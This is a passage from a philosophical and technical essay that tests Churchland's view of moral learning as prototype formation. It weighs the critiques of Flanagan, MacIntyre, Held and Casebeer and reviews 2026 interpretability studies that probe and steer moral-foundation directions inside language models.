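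In an early piece quoted in Ward's *Defending Ethical Naturalism* (2005), Churchland asks whether a child who learns moral distinctions is learning "genuine Moral Truths" or undergoing "mere socialization". In his 1998 paper, he says that children who grow up without decent examples learn quite well, but they learn a twisted set of prototypes that works crudely where they live and fails in the wider society. He also warns that a narrow or skewed set of training examples produces a map that misses the true structure of the social world. Both remarks assume that the social world has a true structure, and his case for this depends on a comparison with science.

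### The parallel with science

Churchland became a moral sceptic in later childhood, when he noticed how much cultures differ and how badly his religious schoolmates argued. He later decided his scepticism was a mistake, because people have disagreed just as widely about nature and reasoned about it just as badly. People conclude from astrology and quack medicine that scientific knowledge is hard to get, not that it is impossible. He traces moral differences between cultures to their economies, their technologies, the dangers they face and their beliefs about what exists.

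The belief in witches shows how a mistake of this kind can affect morals. Churchland observes that the witches condemned in Exodus did not exist, and that the law's victims may have included women with schizophrenia. People who saw such a woman as a witch wrongly expected her to harm the village by magic. Those who gave up the belief no longer had this reason to kill her, so in this case learning about the world corrected a moral practice.

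Churchland thinks moral progress generally happens as each generation teaches its children a set of prototypes, lives under them, finds out what goes wrong, and slowly revises them. The changes are too slow for one person to make alone, so institutions matter. Legislatures, civil services and courts outlast the people who work in them and keep records of what earlier decisions led to, and judges adjust precedents as new cases come up. Laboratories and journals do the same for science. Churchland says the average person today probably understands little more science than a contemporary of Moses did, so it should not surprise us that most moral progress is in institutions too.

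Churchland argues that science and morality each have a fixed part and a changeable part. This is his answer to the objection that science studies a fixed reality, while people make and remake their societies. In science, the laws of nature are fixed, but people use them to build new technology. In morality, he presumes that basic human nature is fixed, but people build different practices and institutions on it. A prosperous city is a success in both fields, because its engineers have allowed for the strength of steel and its lawmakers for what people will put up with.

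Churchland extends the parallel to general theories. Physicists came to see light as electromagnetic waves, and Hobbes, Kant and Rawls each tried to bring our duties under one idea. Churchland expects a successful unification to make moral thinking simpler and more consistent, and to help people with new kinds of problem. These advantages do not guarantee that a theory is true. The doctrine that everyone should stay in the social position they were born into also unifies many duties and quickly settles new cases. Physicists could test the electromagnetic theory further because it implied waves nobody had yet detected, and experimenters then produced radio waves. It is hard to think of a similar discovery that would decide between Kant and Hobbes.

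Churchland measures knowledge by how well someone continues to perform. Ward points out that Churchland does not treat truth, in the usual sense of a match between sentences and facts, as the goal of knowledge in any field. For Churchland, children who learn morals are learning how best to organise their own and their common affairs. He still thinks there is a world independent of our ideas about it, so a performance can fail whatever the performer believes. The difference between knowledge and conformity would then lie in how well a way of life stands up to experience.

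### Whether there has been moral progress

Owen Flanagan, a philosopher who shares much of Churchland's approach, questioned this in 1996. By Churchland's account, Flanagan thinks moral outlooks mostly change in response to local economic and social conditions, without any overall direction. In the same way, a species that grows thicker fur in a cold period and loses it in a warm one has adapted twice without progressing.

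Churchland replies that he finds no relevant difference between moral and scientific thinking. Both use the same kinds of brain mechanism, and both have institutions that learn from experience. He concludes that moral progress is no less possible or likely than scientific progress. He adds that it has probably happened, since the Vatican no longer threatens people with instruments of torture.

The shared mechanism supports less than Churchland claims. A brain learns astrology by adjusting its connections, just as it learns astronomy, so the mechanism alone does not make progress likely. Much depends on whether experience pushes moral beliefs in a consistent direction, as it pushed astronomers away from an earth-centred universe, and Flanagan doubts that it does.

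Two of Churchland's examples from Exodus help to separate the views. One is the ban on charging interest on loans, a practice that a modern industrial economy would collapse without. The change looks like local adaptation. In a poor farming village, a borrower is often a neighbour whose crop has failed, and charging him interest exploits his bad luck. A company that borrows to build a factory is not being exploited in this way. Each rule may suit its time, so the change fits Flanagan's view at least as well as Churchland's.

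Exodus also lets a master beat a slave severely as long as the slave does not die. Most people today think that those who rejected slavery discovered something, and few would say that the old rule and ours are each right for their own time. But the change also had local causes, and the people who judge it an improvement were raised after it. Flanagan could accept that we are right to prefer our view and still deny that history tends towards it.

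Churchland weakens his case by counting too much as progress. He praises modern countries for their banks, corporations and stock markets, and for the new kinds of work they make possible, from labour law to child psychology. Many of these have improved people's lives. But the Atlantic slave trade also depended on credit, insurance and commercial law, so a society can become more complex without treating people better.

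Alasdair MacIntyre thinks morality has declined. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines that a catastrophe destroys science and later generations piece together fragments of it, using its words without the practices that gave them meaning. He thinks something like this has happened to moral language. Before the Enlightenment, people learned the virtues in close communities with shared practices. Now, in Churchland's summary of his view, they have to learn them in a social vacuum.

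Churchland grants MacIntyre's criticisms of two Enlightenment ideas, the person as a calculator of pleasures and pure reason as the source of all moral rules, but he tells a parallel story about science. For some two thousand years, doctors, astronomers and alchemists shared an Aristotelian outlook, and their practices supported one another. That unity is gone, and today's specialists can hardly understand each other. Nobody regards this as a disaster, because medicine and astronomy are so much better. He concludes that a fragmented moral life is likewise a drawback that comes with growing up.

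Churchland regards the Enlightenment's achievement as more a way of learning than any particular doctrine. It established tolerance for communities that live differently, and institutions that could compare the results, criticise some and copy others. He sees the same virtue in science, which permits rival theories and tests them.

This is a good answer to nostalgia. But people accept the loss of Aristotelian science because its successor cures infections and predicts eclipses, successes that an Aristotelian doctor or astronomer would have recognised. MacIntyre can say that morality has no comparable successes, since he and his liberal opponents disagree about what a good life is. The defence of tolerant institutions is stronger, because a community that punishes every critic has little chance of finding its mistakes, whatever they are. The racist and the courtier do badly by this test, since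 the segregated town and the palace both silence the people most likely to object.

### From what is to what ought to be

Even complete knowledge of how people learn morals might not tell us what to do. David Hume observed in 1739 that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. The fact that most people in a place keep their promises does not imply that anyone ought to keep one. Virginia Held made a similar point about cognitive science in 1996, writing, as quoted by Ward, that ethics seeks "recommendations rather than explanations". A scientist might explain exactly how the racist came to see a seat as forbidden to someone, but the explanation would be equally good whether the racist was right or wrong.

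Churchland denies that he derives norms from facts about the brain, and he leaves theories of justice to moral and political thinkers. So he and Held agree more than their reputations as opponents suggest. They disagree about how much brain science helps ethics. Held wants moral philosophers to set their own agenda, while Churchland expects knowledge of moral learning to change how people bring up children, treat offenders and understand one another.

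However, if moral thinkers rather than brain science supply the standard, Churchland still has to explain what makes their standard better than the courtier's. Pointing to the success of their institutions helps only if we know what counts as success.

Ward tries to close the gap using the work of John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who thought all inquiry starts from some practical trouble and succeeds by removing it. If he is right, finding out how things are and finding out what to do are not fundamentally different activities, and both are judged by their results. Ward compares living well in a society to a plant's flourishing. An organism that demands more than its surroundings can provide will damage them and then itself. Societies get such feedback too. For example, the smog that built up over Los Angeles between 1940 and 1960 set off a long struggle among businesses, private organisations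 and governments.

Smog is a convenient example because almost everyone breathes the same air. If it had settled only over the poorest districts, the city could have prospered for decades without doing anything about it. Ward also argues that societies contain many competing stories about how to live, and that a society that refuses to listen to them will eventually fail. Some such societies do fail, but slave-owning societies have lasted for centuries. It would be odd to say that slavery became wrong only when it began to threaten those societies' survival, or that it would have been acceptable if it had lasted forever.

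Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong make a more modest claim in *Naturalizing Ethics*. They accept Hume's point that facts alone cannot prove a moral conclusion, but note that data cannot prove a scientific theory either. In both ethics and science, people argue from evidence to the most reasonable view. Facts about human beings limit which moralities are reasonable, since people everywhere need safety, friendship and some assurance that others will return their help. Flanagan and colleagues compare ethics to ecology, the study of how living things fare in different surroundings.

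Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong do not expect this to produce a single correct morality. Their *What Is the Nature of Morality?* compares a Confucian community that puts social harmony first with one that puts individual freedom first. Each can meet its members' basic needs, and each guides people partly by ruling out the other's priorities. They conclude that some moral claims are true only relative to one such system, but that many possible systems are unacceptable.

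This rules out a town that terrorises a large part of its population, provided those people count as members whose needs the morality has to serve. Under a racist's morality, they often don't count. Flanagan and colleagues recognise that norms might simply express the will of whoever does the socialising. Their appeal to human nature helps, because the people the racist excludes have the same needs as he does. But the argument also requires accepting that the same needs deserve the same attention, which the facts about those needs do not establish.

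The philosopher Philip Kitcher has also tried to base the objectivity of morals on progress without deriving "ought" from "is". In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) doubt that the kind of long-term progress he needs is likely.

### Casebeer's appeal to biological function

William Casebeer, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Churchland's supervision, thinks one can derive moral conclusions from facts. In *Natural Ethical Facts*, Casebeer (2001) proposes that moral claims are ultimately claims about biological function. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. In his version of this idea, a trait's function depends on what has kept it in existence in recent evolutionary history. He thinks human beings as a whole function well or badly in this sense, and that good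 conduct is what helps them function well.

He can then argue from facts to values. Suppose that telling the truth helps people live together, and that living together is part of proper human functioning. If to be good is to contribute to that functioning, then telling the truth is good. Casebeer says that functioning well also supports deep friendships, relieving others' suffering, liberal and democratic institutions, and some variety in ways of living. Facts about function settle some moral questions and only narrow the options in others. A few choices may not affect functioning at all, and people are morally free to make those as they like.

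The obvious objection, from G. E. Moore, is that whatever natural property one identifies with goodness, one can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Casebeer answers with W. V. O. Quine's argument that there is no sharp line between truths that hold by the meanings of words and truths about the world. Someone who knows what the word "water" means can still ask whether water is H₂O, and it is. In the same way, goodness might turn out to be proper function, even though nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word "good".

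This shows that Moore's question does not refute Casebeer, but not that his identification is correct. Chemists accept that water is H₂O because this explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. Casebeer's theory would have to explain our firmest moral judgements equally well, and evolution probably has not favoured only what we admire. Hostility towards outsiders, like that of bonded voles towards strangers, may have helped groups of people survive. If so, it may have a biological function to which the racist could appeal.

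Casebeer could say that this hostility no longer serves people who live in large, mixed societies, or that it interferes with more important functions such as friendship. Both answers are plausible, but he needs a way to rank functions by importance, and natural selection does not obviously provide the ranking he wants. Monarchies have existed for far longer than liberal democracies, and many generations have raised children under them. His confidence that proper functioning favours democracy seems to depend partly on a prior view of what is good for people.

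Flanagan and colleagues agree with Casebeer that an account of morality should fit with the sciences, and that "good" does not need an exact definition. But they do not think moral claims reduce to descriptive ones. They also think that human nature and morality's role in human life leave many moral codes viable.

### What counts as a failure

Churchland's comparison of moral knowledge with science works well where moral outlooks make predictions. A racist usually believes that members of some group are less intelligent or less honest, and he expects them to behave accordingly. When they don't, experience counts against his prototype, just as it would against a bad theory of tides.

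However, social predictions can also make themselves come true, unlike an astronomer's predictions about a planet. If a town expects a group's children to do badly and therefore gives them poor schools, they probably will do badly, and the town will take this as confirmation. To expose the mistake, someone would have to compare the town with another that gave children from the same group good schools. Churchland's tolerant institutions make such comparisons possible, which is a point in their favour.

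The courtier is harder to refute, because he may predict everything correctly. He knows that a word of criticism will end a career, that flattery works better before dinner, and that a tax on salt will ruin some villages but not cause a revolt. If he is morally ignorant, he is mistaken about something other than what will happen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two landowners run estates of the same size for ten years.

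| | Families evicted | Riots | Yearly harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants may not complain | 50 | 0 | 1,000 tonnes |
| Tenants may petition the owner | 5 | 3 | 900 tonnes |

Both owners could have forecast these results exactly and could agree on every number. But the second estate has failed if failure means riots or a smaller harvest, and the first has failed if it means families losing their homes. By contrast, if an astronomer predicts an eclipse for noon and sees it at two o'clock, everyone who wanted to know the time can agree that the prediction was wrong, whatever else they value.

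Science also involves values, as a defender of the parallel might point out, since scientists prefer simple theories and decide how large an error to tolerate. But two astronomers who disagree about the value of simplicity still see the eclipse come two hours late. The two landowners have no such event to settle their dispute, because they disagree about which events matter.

Engineering is a closer comparison than astronomy. Flanagan and colleagues remark that nobody seriously doubts there are better and worse ways to build a bridge. Engineers learn from collapses because everyone agrees that a bridge should stay up. Similarly, almost everyone counts famine, the deaths of children and constant violence as moral failures, probably because of human nature. Where people share such aims, a society can learn from experience how to achieve them, and Churchland's account of moral learning works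 quite well. It works less well when people disagree about whose children matter, which is often what a moral dispute is about.

Churchland could also use his remark about skewed examples. The courtier knows the palace well but seldom meets the villagers who pay for it, so his training has left out most of the kingdom. A wider sample would include their experience. This seems a good reason to distrust his judgement, and it does not assume that any particular policy is wrong. But a king could collect every village's complaints and use them only to decide where to station his soldiers. His sample would be complete, but he would still not treat the complaints as evidence that he was doing wrong.

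### Who sets the error signal

In an artificial network, someone has to decide what counts as a failure before training begins. Suppose that a network judges whether a landlord may turn a family away because of their race, where 1 means permissible and 0 means impermissible, and that its first answer is 0.6. Two trainers may disagree about the correct answer, and therefore about the error:

racist trainer: 1 − 0.6 = +0.4  other trainer: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

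The first error leads the training procedure to raise the output and the second leads it to lower the output, but the procedure is otherwise identical. Each network could eventually agree with its trainer on 95 percent of new cases. This would be good evidence that the network had learned its trainer's pattern, but no evidence that the pattern was right.

The sonar network also relied on its trainer's labels, but a diver could have checked whether an object labelled a rock was actually a mine. Whether a label was correct depended on what lay on the seabed, and the network could track mines by learning from a trainer who tracked them. A moral network could track right and wrong in the same indirect way if its trainers' verdicts did, but there is no agreed way to check those verdicts as a diver could check the sonar labels.

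A language model is first trained to predict text. If a racist pamphlet continues with a slur, the model reduces its error by predicting the slur, so this training rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. In later training, developers reward some answers over others, using people's ratings, written principles or other models' judgements, all of which reflect somebody's choice about what a good answer is.

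Whom developers ask for ratings matters as much as which principles they choose. Suppose a landlord uses a model to write a letter that frightens a tenant into leaving, and gives the letter top marks because it worked. If developers train the model on ratings like this, it will get better at writing such letters. The tenant knows most about what was wrong with the letter, but nobody asked the tenant to rate it. Like the courtier, the model is then trained mainly by the people it serves.

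Parents set a child's error signal too, so dependence on a teacher does not by itself exclude moral knowledge. But a child also has other sources of correction. She gets hurt, makes friends her parents disapprove of, and meets people who suffer under rules she grew up with, and she can come to think that her parents were wrong. A language model's weights usually stay the same after training, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation that goes badly unless its developers retrain it on the record.

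A language model has one advantage over the racist's child because its training text includes the arguments of people who disagreed with one another, such as slaveholders' defences of slavery and former slaves' accounts of it. Ward thinks competing stories within a society give its members the means to criticise what they were taught. Such stories might do the same for a model, unless its later training teaches it to ignore them.

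A network might also contain evidence against its own training. In Guarini's network, one killing that the trainer had classed as wrong lay closer to the permissible cases. A mismatch like this could prompt people to re-examine the case, and Churchland counts greater consistency among the benefits of moral unification. But consistency alone does not determine which judgment to change. Someone who notices that he condemns cruelty to his neighbours but excuses it towards strangers could resolve the inconsistency by condemning both or by excusing both. A network therefore needs some other source of correction to settle on the right answer, whether from its trainers, the people its answers affect, or the arguments it has learned.

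## Whether artificial networks form a moral map

Churchland could only conjecture that the brain has a moral activation space. Researchers can look for one in a language model with public weights, because they can record every unit in every layer while the model reads about a theft. They can also alter the activity and see what the model does next. Guarini had this kind of access to his small network, but he had trained it on moral verdicts. Language models first learn by predicting text, so any moral map they form at that stage develops without anyone supplying verdicts.

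In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported an early sign of such a map. They found a single direction in the activation space of BERT, a language model from 2018, along which actions lay roughly in order of how acceptable people thought them. This order resembles one of the broadest divisions in Churchland's map, between bad actions and praiseworthy ones. Later researchers have looked for finer divisions and tested whether models use them.

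### How to find a concept in a network

Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that researchers want to know whether it represents cruelty. They give the model a set of sentences about cruel acts, such as "She laughed at the man who fell", and a matching set with nothing cruel in them, such as "She waved at the man who jogged". They record the activation pattern that each sentence produces. With invented numbers, the patterns for the cruel sentences might average (0.7, 0.4) and those for the others (0.3, 0.1). The difference is

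(0.7, 0.4) − (0.3, 0.1) = (0.4, 0.3).

The arrow (0.4, 0.3) in the activation space points from ordinary sentences towards cruel ones. Dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). To score a new sentence, researchers multiply its two activity levels by 0.8 and 0.6 and add the results. A sentence with the pattern (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78, which is close to the average score of 0.80 for cruel sentences and far from the average of 0.30 for ordinary ones.

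A linear probe finds a direction by training instead of subtraction. The probe is a single extra unit that takes a layer's activity levels as input. Like an output unit in the sonar network, it turns a weighted sum of these levels into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, to bring this number closer to 1 for cruel sentences and 0 for ordinary ones. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If it sorts them well, a flat boundary through the activation space separates the two kinds, and the probe's weights give the direction at right angles to that boundary.

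A successful probe shows that an observer can extract the information from a model's activations, but the model may never use that information to produce its output.

Steering tests whether the model uses the direction. While the model processes a question, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activation pattern. In the example, adding 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) to the average ordinary pattern turns it into (0.7, 0.4), the average cruel one. If the model then answers as though cruelty were more at issue, and subtracting the direction has the opposite effect, the direction influences its answers. A good test also includes random directions of the same size, since any large enough change to the activations can disturb a network's output. Researchers can also influence a model by describing a persona in its instructions. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian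 MFQ-30* (2026) compares both methods with the same unsteered baseline.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Two detailed studies from 2026 took their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, as Hopp and colleagues did for their brain scans. The theory is that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, or foundations. Some versions have five, and others add liberty as a sixth.

| Foundation | An act that offends against it | Group |
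|---|---|---|
| Care | Mocking a man who has dropped his shopping | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Copying someone's answers in an exam | Individualizing |
| Liberty | Forbidding one's wife to leave the house | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Passing a team's tactics to its rivals | Binding |
| Authority | Shouting down a judge in court | Binding |
| Sanctity | Having a picnic on a stranger's grave | Binding |

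The individualizing foundations protect individuals, and the binding ones hold groups together. The theory predicts that concerns within each set go together, so someone who cares a lot about loyalty tends to care about authority too. Some psychologists think all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. The two sets also do not appear equally clearly in every culture. The theory describes what people care about and does not settle whether, for example, disrespect for a judge is really wrong.

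### Fourteen models and their directions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu and colleagues looked for five of the foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of these trained further to follow instructions. For each foundation, they computed a direction in every layer by taking the difference between the layer's average activations on two sets of one-sentence scenarios, about 200 involving that foundation and a similar number involving breaches of mere convention.

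They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, none of which they had used to compute the directions. In all seven base models, which had not yet been trained in how to behave, and for each of the five foundations, posts about the foundation scored higher on average, in at least one layer, than posts without moral content. So predicting text is apparently enough to produce some moral distinctions, as one would expect from Clark's view of moral language.

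The distinctions were faint, however. In a typical base model, the authority direction gave a random post about authority a higher score than a random post with no moral content about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues reported each direction at the layer where it worked best on the same posts. In other layers, a direction could score moral posts lower than non-moral ones. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, this happened in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations.

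Further training changed the directions but didn't create them. In that Llama model, it reduced the share of wrong-way layers from 33 to 4 percent and made care easier to distinguish. In the smallest Qwen model, it made all five foundations harder to distinguish, so training a model to behave well doesn't always sharpen its moral map.

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on four of the models to see what the moral directions consisted of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. For two of the models, the set had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active at a time. Features tend to be easier to interpret than single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers picked the features nearest to each moral direction, had GPT-5.1 describe the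 texts that activated them most, and had human experts check the descriptions.

Some of the results look like the finer regions of Churchland's map. One feature near the care direction responded to graphic accounts of suffering, including a description of maggots eating a rabbit alive. Others are less convincing. The paper lists a feature for job titles such as "assistant professor" under authority, and one for the quality of scientific studies under fairness. It presents another as a feature for emotional distress, but its own table describes that feature as responding to organisational management. The search found no feature that clearly stood for loyalty.

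### Whether the models use the directions

The same researchers steered the models while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. They added or subtracted each foundation's pattern at strengths of up to 20 percent of the layer's usual activity. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the pattern raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, almost linearly.

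That is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers searched all the layers of each model for the one that responded most strongly in the expected direction, and small pushes to a network often produce nearly straight-line effects. They report no comparison with random directions. The sizes also varied greatly. For the smaller Llama model, the reported slopes imply that the largest push raised the rating by about

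0.2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.08 points

before further training and 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 points after it. For Mistral, the corresponding figures are 0.03 and 0.52. The pushes did little general damage, since scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. Pushing along ten sparse features together usually had a larger effect on the ratings than pushing along the whole direction, though in one model it cost 3.4 points on the knowledge test.

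A second experiment is better evidence that the directions carry moral content and don't just affect how a model fills in one questionnaire. Yu and colleagues pushed the models along the direction from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire about personal values. If the direction represents what its name suggests, concern for others' welfare should rise and attachment to tradition and conformity should fall. The change had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 comparisons. Some of the scores were averages of others, so these are not 84 independent tests, but the result is still hard to dismiss. The models were also expected to become more liberal on a question about political views, but only four of the 14 did. The base version of Mistral moved the wrong way on every measure.

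So the directions seem to modestly affect the answers of some models. Filling in a questionnaire also differs from judging a case, since a model could rate compassion as very important and still miss the humiliation in a joke.

### Six probes and the angles between them

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how the foundations relate to one another inside a network. The study used three small open models: one with about 1 billion weights, one with about 7 billion, and one that divides its work among many subnetworks. Each of six foundations had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, grammar and topic. Probes were trained on 32 of the pairs and tested on the other eight.

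The probes did very well, and in the smallest model each got every test sentence right in at least one layer. But the test had just 16 sentences, and a perfect score on it is compatible with a true accuracy of only 79 percent. Each probe for the smallest model also had 2,049 adjustable numbers and was trained on only 64 sentences. Reblitz-Richardson therefore puts little weight on accuracy and more on the angles between the probes' directions.

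The usual measure of such an angle is its cosine. For two directions of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so they point almost the same way. For (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are at right angles. The cosines between the six foundations would be close to 1 if the foundations were one moral signal under six names, and close to 0 if they were unrelated.

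The average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the foundations are mostly distinct but share something. To check whether any six concepts would share as much, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on non-moral contrasts such as past versus present tense, formal versus informal style, and positive versus negative sentiment. Their average cosine was 0.013.

This control rules out the possibility that the method makes every set of directions overlap. The paper acknowledges one remaining rival explanation. Sentences about betrayal and desecration are upsetting as well as moral, so the six moral directions might overlap because of their shared emotional content. Only one of the six non-moral contrasts was sentiment, so the control could not show whether several emotional directions would also overlap. Researchers could test this with sentences about unpleasant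 things that wrong nobody, such as wasp stings, lost keys and bad weather.

Churchland suggested that training first separates moral matters from the rest and only then divides them into kinds. In copies of the smallest model saved during training, the average cosine started at 0.06, rose to 0.34 over the first 5,000 steps as the six directions came to share a common part, and then slowly fell to 0.29. This rise and fall fits Churchland's suggestion, though the fall is small and comes from a single model.

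In one of the paper's checks, Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from 30 sentences that other researchers had written and tested on people. The new care direction had a cosine of only 0.19 with the original, and the new authority direction only 0.07. Random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the agreement is real. But by the same method, directions for different foundations computed from one set of sentences had an average cosine of 0.41. The "care" direction from one set thus resembles that set's "fairness" direction more than it resembles the other set's "care" direction. Much of this may be noise, since there were only five new sentences per foundation, but it still suggests that a direction named after a moral concept also reflects the particular sentences used to find it.

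### Directions for dilemmas

Churchland held that a situation is morally ambiguous when it is close to more than one prototype. If he is right, the pattern for a conflict between care and authority should partly resemble the patterns for both. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. For each pair, a separate probe was trained to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

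On average, the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, measured at the layer where their share was largest. Pairs of foundations that were not involved accounted for about 4 percent. The direction is therefore connected to the foundations in conflict, but about 88 percent of it remains unexplained. In most cases the two foundations contributed about equally, so the direction did not seem to favor either one.

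The experiment does not establish Reblitz-Richardson's suggestion that the remainder represents the moral conflict itself. The dilemmas read like little stories and the foundation sentences like plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the separation between the two sets of directions to this difference in style. Each dilemma probe also learned from only 16 pairs of sentences, and the resulting uncertainty lowers the overlap. A fairer test would use the same style throughout and compare moral conflicts with non-moral ones, such as a choice between a cheap hotel and a quiet one.

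### Where the two studies disagree

The studies differ most obviously in how easily they could detect moral content. Probes in small models almost never failed, whereas directions in much larger models did only a little better than chance on Reddit posts. The materials probably explain most of this. In the first case, every moral sentence was paired with a neutral one that differed in little else, while Reddit posts are full of digressions and jokes. People have to apply their sense of fairness to material more like the Reddit posts.

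The studies also seem to disagree about which foundations belong together. Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity formed the most consistent pair, and suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and care was fairly isolated too.

The published cosines suggest that the two studies disagree less than they appear to. Sanctity was not the foundation closest to care in any of the three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson prints all the cosines. In a middle layer of the smallest model, care had an average cosine of 0.23 with the other foundations and sanctity 0.24, while the rest averaged between 0.26 and 0.29. Care and sanctity may have been grouped together because neither fitted well with the others. If so, both studies found much the same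 cluster, which includes loyalty and authority, with care and sanctity towards the edges.

Neither study found the division into individualizing and binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could not have confirmed it, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. The predicted split would therefore rank first by luck one time in ten, and the usual standard is one in twenty. It never ranked higher than fourth. Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models, the opposite of the prediction. Loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in any of the models, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions.

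For Churchland, it matters less whether this theory is right than whether moral cases cluster around prototypes. Directions alone do not show that they do, because a boundary can separate two kinds of case even if neither kind is bunched together, as a line on a map can separate people living north of a river from those living south of it. To test for clustering, Reblitz-Richardson had a program group the 7-billion-weight model's patterns for moral sentences without giving it the foundations. The resulting clusters scored at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means they match the foundations no better than chance and 1 means they match perfectly.

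This counts against the idea that the foundations are the main regions of that model's moral space. Churchland might reply that the foundations are too broad to have prototypes, since a punch and an insult both violate care but have little else in common. His own examples were lying, cheating and stealing. The sparse features for narrower things, such as accounts of atrocities, fit his view better, but neither study tested whether a verdict depends on the nearest prototype.

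### Whether two networks can share a concept

Even if a language model contained a perfectly clear moral map, its network would still be wired quite differently from a brain. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in 1992 that such differences undermine Churchland's idea of a shared concept. For Churchland, two concepts are alike if they have similar positions in an activation space. But a position makes sense only relative to the dimensions of its space, just as a grid reference is useless until one knows which map it belongs to. Two brains have different neurons and so different dimensions. Replying that the dimensions stand for the same things in both brains assumes an answer to the original question, which was what makes two people's ideas stand for the same thing.

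In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing distances. The table gives invented distances between three acts in two networks, one with two hidden units and one with three.

| Pair of acts | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing and cheating | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stealing and comforting | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Cheating and comforting | 0.8 | 1.6 |

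Every distance in the second network is twice the corresponding distance in the first, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, the highest possible. The networks arrange the acts in the same way, even if no unit in one matches any unit in the other.

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that had learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They supplied the measurements in four different formats, as if to species with different eyes. Networks that used the same format but started with different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Between networks that used different formats, correlations were above 0.8 for three of the formats and lower for the fourth. Those three formats already resembled one another before any training, which makes the agreement less surprising. But networks with different numbers of hidden units also arranged the colours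 similarly, so it is possible to make the comparison Fodor and Lepore thought impossible.

Churchland called this a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question. Two brain states can occupy corresponding positions and still differ in meaning. Suppose you and I agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but you also believe rocks are alive. Our concepts match on everything I consider, yet it would be odd to say we think of rocks in the same way. In a moral case, two people might rank thefts identically, though one thinks theft wrongs the owner and the other thinks it only offends the king.

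Neuroscientists now routinely make comparisons of this kind, using a method that Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced in *Representational Similarity Analysis* for relating brain recordings to computer models, but the worry about them remains. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how such comparisons can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the underlying mechanisms, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* raises doubts about whether any single measure can capture how alike two brains or networks are. The review *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* finds only weak support for the idea that brains and current AI systems naturally arrive at common representations.

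Matching distances are therefore not enough for a shared concept. They are better evidence if the matching points also respond to the same events and lead to similar actions. If a model and a person both place Johnny's grab for the banana near stealing, predict that Michael will be upset, and move the case elsewhere when told whose banana it was, they seem to have most of what a shared concept requires. The distances help to explain what happens with new cases, such as why someone who has learned about stolen lunches also objects to a stolen bicycle, though Fodor and Lepore would say that only the links to bananas and owners make the concept shared. Neither 2026 study compared distances in a model with people's judgements of how alike two wrongs are, which would directly test whether the model and people share a map.

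### A map with the verdicts reversed

The distances between acts also don't show which side of the map is good. Two networks could have exactly the same distances even if one classified as good everything the other classified as bad, because a mirror image preserves every distance. In both, stealing would lie close to cheating and far from comforting. To tell which network classifies stealing as good, one would have to examine the connections from each map to the network's answers.

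A map that passes steering tests would show that a network encodes moral distinctions and uses them, rather than just repeating moral phrases. The distinctions could still be wrong, because the segregated town's social code could produce an equally tidy map, with a strong direction for knowing one's place.

To have moral understanding in Hills's sense, a model would need to connect a particular verdict with the particular facts that justify it; general directions for care or fairness would not be enough. In the case of Ruth's broken promise, researchers could look for the activity that represents Sam's reliance on her and weaken it while leaving the rest of the story unchanged. If the model condemned Ruth just as firmly and still gave Sam's reliance as the reason, its verdict probably would not have come from that reason.

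## Whether moral skill can be learned from examples alone

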